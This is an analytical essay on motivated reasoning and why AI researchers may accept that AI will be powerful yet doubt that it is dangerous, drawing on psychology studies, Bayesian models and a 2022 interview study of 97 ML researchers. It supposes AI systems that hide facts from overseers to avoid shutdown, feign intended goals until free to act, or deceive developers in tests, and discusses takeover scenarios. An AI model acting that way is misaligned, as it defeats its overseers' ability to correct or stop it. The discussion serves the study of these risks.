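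Kahan and colleagues studied what they called motivated numeracy in 1,111 American adults, in a paper first circulated in 2013. Some participants saw results for a skin cream. Of the patients who used it, 223 improved and 75 got worse, while 107 of those who didn't use it improved and 21 got worse. Only 75% of users improved, compared with 84% of the others, but someone who looks only at the largest number could conclude that the cream works. Numerate participants were much better at avoiding this mistake. Other participants saw the same numbers presented as the results of banning concealed handguns, with the labels arranged so that the correct answer favoured one political side or the other. Highly numerate people were then 45 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their politics, compared with 25 points for less numerate people.

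The claim that numeracy widens the gap has not held up well. Emil Persson and colleagues found little support for it in a preregistered 2021 replication. In 2023, Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large, representative American sample. There is better evidence for the simpler finding that people misread numbers they dislike. *Science Denial Across the Political Divide*, by Anthony Washburn and Linda Skitka, reports this to a similar degree among liberals and conservatives. So there isn't good evidence that clever people are especially biased, but cleverness doesn't seem to protect them from bias either.

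Training in a field may protect people from bias on questions within that field. In 2016, Kahan and colleagues gave judges legal interpretation problems with details designed to provoke their political sympathies. The judges mostly agreed with each other regardless of their politics, but they split like everyone else over the risks of climate change and marijuana. Whether AI researchers are protected in the same way when they assess AI risk depends on what their training covers. Yampolskiy thinks it covers the wrong thing, and compares them to experts on cement, who aren't necessarily experts on where to put the emergency exits. His point is fair when the question is how an advanced system might escape control. It is less fair when the question is whether a particular training method would produce a system that pursues its own goals, because knowing how the methods work should help answer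 that.

### Whether power flatters and danger threatens

All of this would explain selective persuasion only if AI researchers liked the claim that AI will transform the world and disliked the claim that it might kill everyone. They would have obvious reasons to, since the first claim makes their work the most important there is and the second means they might have to stop doing it.

Many AI researchers have disliked the claim that AI will become extremely powerful. A panel of experts convened by the main American AI society reported in 2009 that it was sceptical of both an intelligence explosion and a large-scale loss of control. Some researchers worry that grand promises will lead to disappointment and another "AI winter", a period when funding dries up. Others associate talk of superintelligence with Hollywood, and critics quoted by Yampolskiy called the subject "hype" and "magical thinking".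 Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, pointed out that people may reject the prospect of superintelligence because they find it hard to feel good about themselves if computers are about to surpass them. Researchers who have built their identity on being clever seem at least as prone to this as anyone else.

A person who wants to avoid the conclusion can also deny either claim. The computer scientist Stuart Russell noticed that some AI researchers responded to warnings by denying that their field would ever reach its goals. He compared them to a bus driver who heads for a cliff and assures the passengers that the bus will run out of petrol first. This is also motivated reasoning, but it is the reverse of selective persuasion, because these researchers reject the claim about AI's power.

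The objections Yampolskiy collected suggest that both ways of avoiding the conclusion, denying AI's power and denying its danger, are popular. Of the 13 objections listed as technical, four deny that AI will be so powerful, for example by claiming that superintelligence or self-improvement is impossible. The other nine claim that powerful AI wouldn't be dangerous or that people could correct it. Examples include the claims that people could switch it off, that it would be too intelligent to make stupid mistakes, and that it wouldn't want power unless someone programmed it to. Because these are types of objection, the list doesn't show how many researchers hold each one.

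A motivated researcher may reject whichever claim is easier to doubt given the evidence. In *The case for motivated reasoning* (1990), Kunda argued that people tend to reach the conclusions they want, but only if they can construct a justification that seems reasonable. When AI systems were weak, it was easy to justify doubting their future power. That becomes harder as the systems improve, while the danger from systems that don't exist yet remains difficult to test. A researcher who had always wanted to reject both claims could then accept that AI will be powerful but still deny that it will be dangerous. This researcher would look just like one who was persuaded only of AI's power because that conclusion was flattering.

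Danger can also attract researchers, because a technology that could end civilization is momentous to work on and they might enjoy being among the few people responsible enough to handle it. Climate research provides a partial parallel. According to The Living Library's *How people update beliefs about climate change*, people who strongly believe in man-made climate change and favour an international agreement revised their beliefs far more after unexpectedly bad news than after good news. People can evidently welcome a frightening forecast when it supports what they already think. A newer paper, *Optimistic bias in updating beliefs about climate change*, found no significant difference overall in its first study, where about 43% of participants gave more weight to good news and 48% to bad news. These results give little reason to assume that any given audience will find a threat unwelcome.

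Pay and career give researchers the clearest incentive to reject the claim that AI is dangerous, but the strength of that incentive depends on what they would have to do if they accepted it. A researcher would lose a great deal by resigning, but almost nothing by moving to their employer's safety team or continuing in the same job with a stronger sense of responsibility. It is therefore a mistake to infer a motive from someone's job title without asking what they think the claim would require of them.

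### Accusing the sceptics of bias

In a paper surveying objections to AI risk, Yampolskiy accuses many AI researchers and executives of an "obvious conflict of interest", because their reputation, funding, stock options and future opportunities depend on developing AI without obstruction. He compares them with tobacco companies that called cigarettes safe and oil companies that dismissed climate change. He also suspects optimism and confirmation bias, and thinks some sceptics haven't read the literature or have met only weak versions of the argument.

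The comparison with tobacco is not very good. By Yampolskiy's own account, the oil companies knew better, so they were lying, whereas a researcher engaged in motivated reasoning sincerely believes that the danger is small. This matters in practice because better evidence might change the researcher's mind but won't change a liar's.

His explanations also barely allow for honest disagreement. He writes that it is difficult for "a sharp mind" to study the best work on AI risk and remain unconvinced. Yet some respondents to the informal survey of people working on long-term AI risk put the chance of disaster from misaligned AI below 5%. They knew the literature and had, if anything, a professional interest in the danger being real.

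Safety advocates also have interests of their own. Yampolskiy acknowledged that, as an AI safety researcher, he would benefit if the field flourished, and joked that not wanting AI to exterminate him was another conflict of interest. Someone who has spent ten years warning of a catastrophe has a reputation, and perhaps a grant, to protect. Less money is usually at stake than at an AI company, but the experiments on self-image suggest that money may not be the strongest motive. An organization that sells AI while warning about it could have an interest in both promoting AI and describing it as dangerous.

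In a review of bias in interpreting research, MacCoun (1998) observed that accusations of bias tend to sound indignant because they allege that someone has broken a norm of science. He drew on the sociologist Robert Merton, who thought that scientists should set aside their own prejudices and judge claims without regard to who makes them. Yampolskiy's charge relies on the first norm but is in tension with the second. That AI researchers own shares in AI companies is a reason to check their arguments carefully, but it can't show which step of an argument is wrong. Yampolskiy proposed having juries of scientists from other fields weigh the evidence on particular claims. Such a jury would have less at stake, but someone would have to teach it the subject, and both sides would want to choose that person.

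### Making a threatening message easier to accept

If people reject a message because it threatens their sense of themselves, strengthening that sense beforehand should help them accept it. In self-affirmation, people try to do this by writing about a value that matters to them, such as family or friendship, before reading something unwelcome. Sherman and colleagues found that coffee drinkers who had affirmed a value accepted a warning about caffeine more readily than those who had not. *How self-affirmation reduces defensive processing of threatening health information* (2009) tested for the effect in the automatic responses of 84 coffee drinkers and non-drinkers. Among the coffee drinkers, affirmation made thoughts of the threat come to mind more easily.

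Having people affirm their values before they read a threatening health message makes them slightly more accepting of it on average. Tracy Epton and colleagues combined dozens of such experiments in 2015 and estimated that affirmation raised acceptance by 0.17 standard deviations and changes in behaviour by 0.32. The same method could help test why researchers reject the claim that AI is dangerous. If they are defending themselves against it, affirming their values first should make them rate the danger higher, whereas it should have no effect if they just can't follow the argument. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.17, an experimenter would need about 540 researchers in each group, so a null result from a small workshop would be weak evidence that they aren't defensive.

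A better explanation is an imperfect test of whether researchers were confused, because it can also help people who are being defensive. *Undoing the Effects of Seizing and Freezing*, by Lauren Block and Patti Williams, found that people at risk resisted warnings about caffeine and the fat substitute olestra, but became less defensive when prompted to think further about the consequences. If a longer discussion of AI risk raises researchers' estimates of danger, they may have been confused before or avoiding the subject.

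The other approach is to offer a remedy. Research on fear appeals (messages that try to change behaviour by frightening people) has long suggested that they work better when people also learn something they can do. Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015) combined 248 samples, totalling over 27,000 people, and found that fear appeals worked on average, with an effect of 0.29 standard deviations. The appeals worked better when they included a statement that the recommended action was feasible and effective, and the researchers found no circumstances in which they reliably backfired. Gjalt-Jorn Peters and colleagues (2013) analysed a much smaller set of experiments that varied both the threat and people's ability to deal with it, and found that threat changed behaviour only when people felt able to act. Both analyses support including a remedy, but they differ on whether a frightening message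 without one is useless or merely weaker.

Averages can also hide people who react badly. Steffen Nestler and Boris Egloff gave 297 people either a mild or a frightening text about caffeine, and Big Think reports that the frightening one backfired for some readers. Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer found in 2011 that dire climate messages without a solution increased scepticism among people who strongly believed that the world is just, while dire messages with a solution reduced it. When Willer, Abeles and colleagues set out to replicate this in *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* (2021), they noted that psychologists still disagreed about it. Presenting a threat in terms of the audience's own values may not help much. FORRT's *Red, white, and blue enough to be green* records a failed replication from 2026, in which environmental appeals based on conservative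 values did not close the gap between liberals and conservatives.

Advice on communicating AI risk has tended towards caution. Yampolskiy passes on recommendations for general audiences that include citing credible people, comparing AI with nuclear energy, and avoiding overly vivid disaster scenarios. None of these gives an AI researcher anything to do. A moratorium would be a remedy, but solution aversion predicts that researchers will dislike it, and no individual can bring one about. A researcher can, however, quickly join a company that promises to build powerful AI carefully, for good pay and without changing profession. By the logic of the fear appeal studies, having that remedy available should make the danger claim unusually easy to accept, and a researcher who accepts the claim for that reason will go to work on more powerful AI.

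## How an unbiased reader could accept only half

A reader may judge the case for AI risk fairly and still be convinced of AI's power but not its danger. The danger claim needs more steps than the capability claim and rests on a different kind of evidence, so a fair reader has no reason to accept the two equally.

### Two probabilities

Write C for the capability claim and D for a catastrophe from the powerful AI it describes. D can't happen without C, so

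P(D) = P(C) × P(D given C).

Suppose a computer scientist initially sees a 20% chance of extremely powerful AI and a 10% chance that such AI would cause a catastrophe if it came. The argument raises the first figure to 60% and leaves the second at 10%.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI, P(C) | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Catastrophe if powerful AI comes, P(D given C) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Catastrophe, P(D) | 0.02 | 0.06 |
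| Powerful AI without catastrophe | 0.18 | 0.54 |

This person would probably say that the part about power was convincing and the part about danger wasn't. Yet they now think a catastrophe is three times as likely as before. For P(D) not to rise, P(D given C) would have to fall to 0.02/0.6, or about 0.033, so the argument would have to leave them thinking powerful AI is only a third as dangerous as they had thought. Going by the experiments on backlash, arguments rarely do that, although good experience with AI systems might.

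The chance of powerful AI without catastrophe also triples, from 18% to 54%, which gives the computer scientist more reason to find the field attractive. How much more depends on their values. If success has value *v* and a catastrophe has value −*L*, the expected value is P(C) × (0.9*v* − 0.1*L*), which is positive if a catastrophe is less than nine times as bad as success is good. Tripling P(C) triples the total but can't change its sign. So even if two engineers agree on every probability in the table, one who thinks of a catastrophe as a very bad industrial accident will feel more drawn to AI, while one who thinks of it as human extinction may see three times as much reason to stop it.

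An interviewer who asks only "How worried are you about AI?" will get an answer about P(D), which can rise even if the danger claim has persuaded no one. To find out whether that claim persuaded anyone, the interviewer has to ask how likely a catastrophe is *if* powerful AI comes.

### Bias as a weight on evidence

Bias is easier to describe with odds than with probabilities. A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25, and a 60% chance is odds of 3 to 2, or 1.5. Under Bayes' rule, a person multiplies their prior odds by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The computer scientist's odds on C rose from 0.25 to 1.5, so they treated the evidence for AI's power as having a likelihood ratio of 6.

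Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition and leaves room for a weight, *w*:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + *w* × log likelihood ratio

An unbiased reader has *w* = 1. Someone who ignores the evidence has *w* = 0, someone who gives it too little weight has a *w* between 0 and 1, and backlash would require a negative *w*. In motivated rejection of the danger claim, a reader has a lower *w* for evidence of danger than for evidence of power because of what they want to be true.

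Suppose the argument for danger also deserves a likelihood ratio of 6. An unbiased reader who starts at 10% should end at 40%, but a reader with *w* = ¼ ends at only about 15%. A reader with *w* = 1 who thinks the argument deserves a ratio of about 1.6 also ends at about 15%. The change in a reader's log odds depends only on the product of the weight and the log likelihood ratio, so an observer who sees the beliefs before and after can't tell whether the reader is biased or finds the argument weak. If the observer sees only the final belief, it's also possible that the reader started out more sceptical.

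An observer has to know how strong the argument is to call the reader biased, but the two disagree about its strength. A safety advocate who thinks the argument deserves a 6 will think the researcher is in denial, while the researcher will think the advocate overrates a mediocre argument.

A low weight doesn't require a motive either. *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (Little and Nunnari, 2025) reviews experiments in which people learn exactly how reliable a piece of information is. People generally move in the direction Bayes' rule requires, though not perfectly. A researcher who is slow to change their mind about everything will be slow to accept the danger claim too. Motives could produce the same slowness. *Motivated Reasoning and Democratic Accountability* (Little, Schnakenberg and Turner, 2022) models elections in which voters want to reach particular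 conclusions. In the model, voters with different preferences end up with different beliefs, and what a politician does has less influence on what any of them believe.

### When the same evidence should push people apart

Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, showed that two people who both follow Bayes' rule can change their beliefs in opposite directions after seeing the same evidence. Psychologists had long treated such polarization as proof that somebody was reasoning badly. In the paper's simplest example, Alice and Bob see an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and agree that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing white and Bob thinks Jones is, so Alice becomes more confident that Smith is the stronger player and Bob becomes more confident that Jones is.

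Their account of the 1979 death penalty experiment is similar. Suppose Alice is 80% sure that the death penalty deters murder, and also 80% sure that most experts think it doesn't. Bob believes the reverse on both points. They agree that any given study has a 90% chance of finding the truth if the experts are right, but only a 50% chance if the experts are wrong, because of the experts' bias. Alice and Bob then read one study on each side.

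If the experts are right, the chance of those two results is 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%. If the experts are wrong, it is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. A split result is therefore evidence that the experts are wrong. Alice thinks the experts deny deterrence, so her confidence in it rises from 80% to about 88%. Bob thinks the experts believe in deterrence, so his confidence in it falls from 20% to about 12%. Both have calculated correctly, and neither prefers one answer to the other.

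This works only because Alice and Bob disagree about something besides deterrence that affects what the studies mean. If they differed only in how likely they initially thought deterrence was, the same studies would have to move them in the same direction. Jern and colleagues simulated 20,000 random cases for each of several arrangements that allow people to move apart, and the simulated people moved apart in about 5% to 12% of cases.

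They also tested 417 people with an invented medical problem, in which a patient had one of four diseases and two test results conflicted. When Bayes' rule implied that people should become surer of their first diagnosis, more of them did than in a control group, but never a majority. In one version, 43% became surer, compared with 22% of the control group. In another, the most common response was to become less sure. So people take some account of their background beliefs, but many make mistakes in doing so. Jern and colleagues claimed only that the results couldn't show that the Stanford students of 1979 had reasoned badly, not that the students had reasoned well.

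One of the older studies they discuss is closer to AI. In 1991 Scott Plous had supporters and opponents of nuclear power read about a real breakdown that operators had safely contained. Supporters became more confident that nuclear power was safe, and opponents more confident that it wasn't. Jern and colleagues suggest that supporters already expected breakdowns and learned from the containment, while opponents thought a safe plant wouldn't have breakdowns at all. Two AI researchers could disagree in the same way about a model that tries to deceive its developers in a test and gets caught. One would conclude that testing works, and the other that training produces deceptive models.

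Some patterns of reasoning are still unjustified whatever a person's background beliefs. Jern and colleagues describe a gambler who becomes surer that a roulette wheel favours red whether the next spin is red, black or green. If one result should raise a person's confidence, some other possible result has to lower it. A researcher makes the gambler's mistake by taking a model's good behaviour as proof that it is safe and its bad behaviour as a harmless bug that proves how primitive it is. So does a safety advocate who counts bad behaviour as evidence of danger and good behaviour as evidence that the model is hiding something.

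The philosopher Kevin Dorst thinks explanations like Jern's leave out an important part of the problem. In *Rational Polarization*, he points out that under standard Bayesian assumptions, a person's current opinion must match their best estimate of what they will rationally think later. If a student can predict that four years at a particular university will make them more liberal, they should already have changed their mind. But people often make such predictions about themselves, and background beliefs don't explain how that could be rational. Dorst argues that it can be, but only by giving up some of the standard assumptions. If an engineer joining an AI company expects two years there to make them less worried, but doesn't expect to learn anything that would justify the change, they have a reason to distrust it.

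### Looking harder for a flaw

People tend to examine unwelcome evidence more closely, and the experiments on enzyme tests and journal reviewers made this look like a vice. Kelly, in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, defends some of it. He imagines Socrates giving Cebes, who doesn't believe the soul is immortal, an argument that it is. In one case, Cebes reasons that the conclusion is false, so the argument must have a flaw, and stops there. In the other, he also suspects a flaw, but this leads him to check the argument more carefully, and he finds a real equivocation. He keeps his opinion in both cases because of what he already believed, but he has a good reason only in the second. That reason is the equivocation, which would damage the argument just as much if a believer in immortality had found it.

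Kelly says the same of flaws that people find because they want to find them. The philosopher Robert Nozick openly set out to refute arguments against free will because he wanted to be able to conclude that people have it. He went wrong if this desire made him overrate his objections, but his motive doesn't matter if it led him to find a real mistake in an argument. The same applies to an AI researcher whose stock options give them a reason to look for flaws in the argument that AI is dangerous.

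Looking harder at evidence can also reveal other explanations for it. How strongly evidence supports a hypothesis depends on which alternatives a person knows about, so someone who thinks of a good alternative should find the evidence less convincing. Kelly compares this with science, where researchers spend far more effort explaining results that don't fit the accepted theory than results that do, and few people call this unreasonable.

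A person who checks only unwelcome arguments for flaws will, over time, find many in one side's case and few in the other's, even if every flaw is real. Kelly thinks someone who doesn't know about this tendency can reasonably believe what their evidence supports, but someone who does should become less confident in the beliefs it has probably favored. For an AI researcher, that would mean spending as long checking the reasons for thinking powerful AI will be safe as the reasons for thinking it won't.

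### Telling motive from prior belief

Many experiments on motivated reasoning can't separate what people want to be true from what they already think is true. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, criticized the two most common designs. In one, participants read about identical methods that lead to either a welcome or an unwelcome conclusion. For most people the unwelcome conclusion is also more surprising, which is a fair reason to suspect the method. In the other, participants see identical information endorsed by either their own party or the opposing one. The endorsement changes both whose side the information seems to be on and how trustworthy the source seems.

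Mahoney's experiment with journal reviewers used the first design, so it has the same weakness. Kunda's caffeine experiment is harder to explain without bias because it compared women with men.

Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, found the same problem throughout research on climate opinion. A climate sceptic may dismiss a scientific report to protect a belief, or because they honestly don't trust scientists, and would give the same survey answers either way. A sceptic who distrusts scientists needs evidence from someone they do trust, but better evidence may do little to persuade one who is protecting a belief.

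Druckman and McGrath found few studies that directly varied people's goals. In one, Toby Bolsen and colleagues told some participants that they would have to justify their position on an American energy law of 2007. These participants ignored which party had endorsed the law. Without that instruction, people supported the law when their own party endorsed it and opposed it when the other party did. This is better evidence of a motive, because the participants had the same information and differed only in their reason for thinking about it.

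Another approach is to use evidence whose value is known, as Thaler did in *The Fake News Effect* (2020). Participants first gave a guess that they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message that the true answer was higher, or lower, than their guess, and judged whether the message was accurate. Since they had considered both equally likely, the message gave them no clue to its accuracy. They still tended to trust messages that moved their beliefs in the direction they preferred. Nobody can run this test on the case for AI risk, though, because nobody knows what its likelihood ratio should be.

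Little and Nunnari found a way to test for bias with realistic arguments by changing only the order in which people receive information. An unbiased person should reach the same conclusion in any order. If learning which side they are on gives people a motive, they should be more biased when they learn it before reading the arguments than after. In the first experiment, people read about real American ballot propositions and which party's politicians supported them. The endorsements had more than twice the influence of a reason in favour, but they mattered no more when they came first, which suggests people were using them as information.

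In the second experiment, participants had to argue for or against a proposition, with sides assigned at random. Those who learned their side only after reading the information were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for the proposition if they had to argue for it than if they had to argue against it. Among those who knew their side from the start, the difference was nearly 12%. Both groups read the same information, so the extra bias came from reading it as advocates.

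### The case for bias

None of this shows that people are unbiased. If the same survey answers fit both explanations, they can't refute either. Williams (2023), in *The case for partisan motivated reasoning*, accepts that the critics are right about much of the evidence but still thinks bias explains the whole pattern better. Americans' views on abortion predict their views on climate change and the minimum wage, although these issues have no obvious logical connection. Critics can reply that people get all three views from the same trusted sources. Williams proposes that party loyalty makes people want to argue for the party's interests, so they come to reason like its press secretary without noticing.

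Williams also points out that what a person wants can decide which evidence they look for or how much they trust it, even if they then apply Bayes' rule correctly. An AI researcher who distrusts everyone who writes about AI risk will reasonably give those writers' arguments little weight, but the distrust may have started because they were criticizing the researcher's work.

Little and Nunnari's results fit this theory fairly well if the press secretary works only when people have to argue a position. Telling people which side their party was on did not change how they read the arguments, but having them make a case did. If that carries over to AI, an engineer reading about the risks alone at home may judge them quite fairly. A founder who has to defend a company to journalists would be more prone to bias, as would a safety advocate who debates the subject for a living. Recruiting by debate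 could also be counterproductive, since a researcher whom an advocate challenges has to start arguing before they have thought about the question.

Rejecting every step of the case for danger isn't good evidence that a researcher is biased, though it can look especially suspicious because it would be a convenient coincidence for all the steps to fail. Keith Holyoak and Dan Simon had people judge a lawsuit that turned on six separate issues, and told some of them that the defendant was honest and others that he was dishonest. The description changed their views on all six, including whether an online message board is more like a newspaper or a telephone. Jern and colleagues argue that this can be rational, because a dishonest person's claims are all less likely to be true. Researchers who think AI safety writers are unreliable may be reasoning the same way.

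### Why the danger claim is easier to doubt

Karnofsky thought that people accept the capability claim first because it is easier to understand. A reader who understands both perfectly well could still find the danger claim weaker. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, divides the case for danger into three steps:

1. AI systems more capable than any human are likely to pursue goals.
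2. Those goals are likely to be about as bad for people as an empty universe.
3. Systems with such goals would be able to take control of the future from people.

A reader who thinks each of the three steps in the danger argument is 70% likely, given the ones before it, should think there is a 0.7³, or about 34%, chance that all three hold. They can agree with every step and still think the conclusion is probably false. The 34% figure can understate the danger, because a catastrophe might not require all three steps. The capability claim also has steps, but people can skip most of them by watching AI systems improve.

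The danger claim has also depended more on abstract argument. Many scientists distrust long, untested chains of reasoning, whatever the conclusion. Suppose a researcher applies the same rule to both claims, giving full weight to demonstrations and half weight to abstract arguments. A demonstration of power with a likelihood ratio of 6 raises their estimate of C from 20% to 60%. An abstract argument for danger with the same ratio raises their estimate of P(D given C) from 10% to only 21%, rather than the 40% it would reach with full weight.

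We can check whether readers apply the rule evenly by looking at how they treat abstract arguments they like. Someone who dismisses the case for danger as speculation but accepts that a truly intelligent machine would be too wise to do harm is applying the rule selectively. Even when applied evenly, the rule can be a bad guide to action, because the most direct evidence that AI can cause a catastrophe would be a catastrophe, and that evidence would come too late to use.

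Grace's own objections show how someone can accept the capability claim and still have reasons to doubt the danger claim. In most of them, she assumes that AI will be very capable. She runs AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, so she can hardly have rejected the argument to protect a career in building AI.

She objects to the first step by arguing that "goal-directed" can mean several things. A system that always does whatever best achieves some goal would have a reason to seize any resource that might help. But a system could reliably tidy a house, or try to make Walmart profitable, without searching for every possible way to do it. Customers might prefer this milder kind of system because the extreme kind would be hard to use safely. She also imagines a future in which most demand is for tools like the 2022 versions of GPT and DALL-E, which turned inputs into outputs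 without trying to achieve anything. That future now looks less likely because AI companies sell agents, but her distinction between mild and extreme goal-seeking still applies to those agents.

Grace's objection to the second step is that an AI's values could differ slightly from human ones without disaster, since people's values already differ from one another's. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that human values are fragile, because leaving out a single one, such as the dislike of boredom, could ruin the future. Grace replies that leaving out the nose would also ruin a picture of a face, but AI that learns from photographs almost never makes that mistake. She thinks leaving something out is the kind of error people make when writing a list from memory.

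This is a strong reply to the idea that nobody could ever write down what people value. It is weaker, as Grace acknowledges, against the possibility that a system learns what people value but pursues something else. A system that understood its situation might pretend to have the intended goals until it was free to act on others, which could be almost anything. A commenter on the post added that anyone can see when a face has gone wrong, but checking whether a system has learned the right values is much harder.

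On the third step, Grace argues that people are powerful mostly because they share what they learn, and much less because of individual intelligence. A genius in the Stone Age might have struggled all day to get a pot of water. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann working on it. An AI somewhat cleverer than any person therefore shouldn't be able to outdo a whole society. But she thinks AI systems would probably be better than people at absorbing shared knowledge and at coordinating, and many systems working together might well outdo people. The objection is stronger against a sudden takeover by one machine than against a gradual loss of control to millions of them.

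Finally, Grace replaces "AI system" with "corporation" throughout the argument. Corporations pursue goals that differ from what people want, and they can do far more than any individual. Yet few people expect them to end humanity. Someone could answer that corporations consist of people, who can refuse to go along, or that corporations aren't clever enough. Grace accepts that this may be right, but says the argument for danger must then include those differences and show that they matter.

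Grace concluded that existential risk from AI is "a reasonable concern", but did not see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely. A researcher who agreed with her would think AI might well be dangerous, yet an advocate who puts the chance of disaster at 90% might count that researcher as unpersuaded. A researcher could also repeat her objections without having weighed them, whereas Grace describes, for nearly every objection, what the world might look like if it were right. For instance, she describes a world where companies have no trouble making AI without goals of its own and training never produces an agent unexpectedly. A sceptic who makes predictions like these has said what evidence would count against their view, and other people can check whether they change their mind if it appears.

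## What AI researchers accepted when shown the arguments

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 machine learning researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each and presented both halves of the AI risk argument to them. The interviews are dated, since ChatGPT didn't exist yet and Gates's example of an impressive system was GPT-3, a much weaker predecessor. But they remain the most detailed record of how AI researchers respond when someone explains the argument to them in person.

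Gates chose 92 of the researchers from submissions to NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and found the other five through recommendations. Their median age was 30, and about two-thirds worked only in universities. Three-quarters had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment. Maheen Shermohammed later counted their answers, with Gates's help, in *analyze transcripts*.

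### How many accepted only half

Gates began with AI's power, describing ten years of progress and suggesting that it might continue with more money and talent and better hardware. Gates then asked whether AI would ever be able to do every job that people do now, including a scientist's or a chief executive's, and if so, when. At some point in the conversation, 73 of the 97 researchers said that such AI would come. Believing that it will come eventually is weaker than believing the capability claim, which concerns a period the listener cares about. Only 23 of the 73 ever gave a date within 50 years.

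For the danger claim, Gates asked people to imagine an AI chief executive told to maximize profit without exploiting anyone or running out of money. Engineers have trouble turning such instructions into mathematics that a system can optimize, so Gates asked about the argument that very intelligent systems won't optimize "exactly what their designers intended", and that this is dangerous. The imaginary chief executive also notices that its plans fail when people switch it off, so it leaves awkward facts out of its memos to them. Gates asked whether highly intelligent systems would have an incentive to stop people from shutting them off or limiting them, and whether that was dangerous.

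Of the 95 researchers who answered the question about designers' intentions, 55 called the argument valid at some point. For the shutdown argument, 55 of 91 researchers called it valid at some point.

These totals don't settle how many people accepted AI's power but not its danger, since any number from 16 to 40 would fit them. But *analyze transcripts* also gives a correlation of 0.28197 between the answers on power and on designers' intentions, among the 92 people who answered both. For yes-or-no answers, the correlation is *ad* − *bc*, divided by the square root of the product of the four row and column totals. Here *a* people said yes to both questions, *d* said yes to neither, and *b* and *c* said yes to only one. A single set of whole numbers fits both the totals and the correlation:

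(46 × 14 − 26 × 6) / √(72 × 20 × 52 × 40) = 488 / 1,730.66 ≈ 0.28197

The same method works for the shutdown argument, where the correlation was 0.26505 among 89 people.

| Position | Designers' intentions | Avoiding shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| AGI will come, and the argument is valid | 46 (50%) | 49 (55%) |
| AGI will come, but never called the argument valid | 26 (28%) | 23 (26%) |
| AGI won't come, but the argument is valid | 6 (7%) | 6 (7%) |
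| AGI won't come, and never called the argument valid | 14 (15%) | 11 (12%) |

Accepting both claims was the most common position, about twice as common as accepting only AI's power. Still, like the friend in Karnofsky's story, 26 of the 72 people who expected such AI never accepted that it would be dangerous if it failed to do what its designers intended.

Researchers who believed in AI's power were also more likely to believe in its danger. Of those who expected AGI, 64% accepted the argument about designers' intentions, compared with 30% of those who didn't expect it. This is the opposite of what we would expect if believing in AI's power made researchers complacent about its danger.

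Any difference is odd, because Gates had asked people to assume highly intelligent systems. The question was therefore about the danger *if* powerful AI comes, or P(D given C). Someone who thought such AI impossible could still have called the argument valid, as six people did. Some of the other 14 may have ignored the assumption and answered that the danger would never arise. Others may distrust all speculation about advanced AI, or want to avoid the conclusion so badly that they deny every part of it.

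### How firm the answers were

Shermohammed and Gates counted anyone who ever called an argument valid as accepting it. But 58 people called the argument about designers' intentions invalid at some point, so at least 18 of the 95 called it both valid and invalid. A stricter count would put more people in the group that accepted only AI's power. One person sorted most of the answers without blinding, and nobody checked all of the sorting.

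The question's wording adds to the uncertainty. Gates asked whether the failure would be "dangerous", not whether it could cause a catastrophe or harm the people who built the system, so a researcher might have agreed while picturing a bankrupt company. The word "exactly" could have lowered agreement, because people could object that a system can be safe enough without doing exactly what its designers want, and some did. Seventeen people volunteered that they worried more about misuse of AI, and 11 that other large risks were more dangerous.

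Other common objections were that researchers would solve the problem in the normal course of developing AI, that people would test systems before releasing them, and that humans have alignment problems too. Researchers most often answered the shutdown argument by saying that nobody would design the system's objective that way, or that people or other AI systems would supervise it. These replies address the argument, so the people who gave them had understood at least its outline. Many also amount to trusting the field to deal with the problem. That belief is comfortable for people in the field, though engineers do routinely fix faults that outsiders worry about.

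The difficulty of the arguments doesn't seem to have been a large obstacle to accepting them. Thirty of the 55 people who accepted the argument about designers' intentions had never heard of AI alignment, so they were probably hearing the argument for the first time. However, Gates was there to answer questions, and a couple of sentences about a chief executive are much easier to follow than the full argument that AI could cause a catastrophe.

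There is also little sign that researchers with more to lose were more resistant. Academics were slightly more likely than people in industry to accept both danger arguments, but the gap was well within the margin of error. Researchers at higher-ranked universities were more likely to accept both, with a correlation of 0.37 among 67 people, and those who accepted them tended to have more influential publications. If researchers simply rejected arguments that threatened their work, the most successful should have been the hardest to convince, since they have presumably invested the most in the field. Perhaps they felt secure enough to consider an unwelcome argument, as people do after self-affirmation. Or the correlation may be partly chance, since Shermohammed and Gates examined a great many correlations and didn't correct for the number.

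### What the conversations changed

Gates didn't ask people for their views before explaining the arguments, so the table shows their final views but not how much those views had changed. The only sign that people changed their minds about AI's power is that nine of the 30 who said at some point that AGI would never come also gave a date for it. Gates checked four of those nine transcripts and found that the denial came first. But four of the nine thought AGI was more than 200 years away, which is a small change from never. Nobody made a similar count for the danger claim, so we can't tell from the interviews whether people changed their minds more about AI's power or its danger.

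Late in the study, Gates also began asking people whether they had changed their minds about anything. Twenty-four of 58 said yes, but Gates tended to skip the question with people who seemed unmoved or annoyed.

The follow-up was less selective. In July 2022, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers, and 82 replied. Forty-two of them (51%) said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had caused them to take new actions at work. Those are high figures for a single conversation, although people may have wanted to be polite to an interviewer they liked. It is also unclear which beliefs changed. A researcher could have answered yes after becoming more worried about AI or more excited about what it might do.

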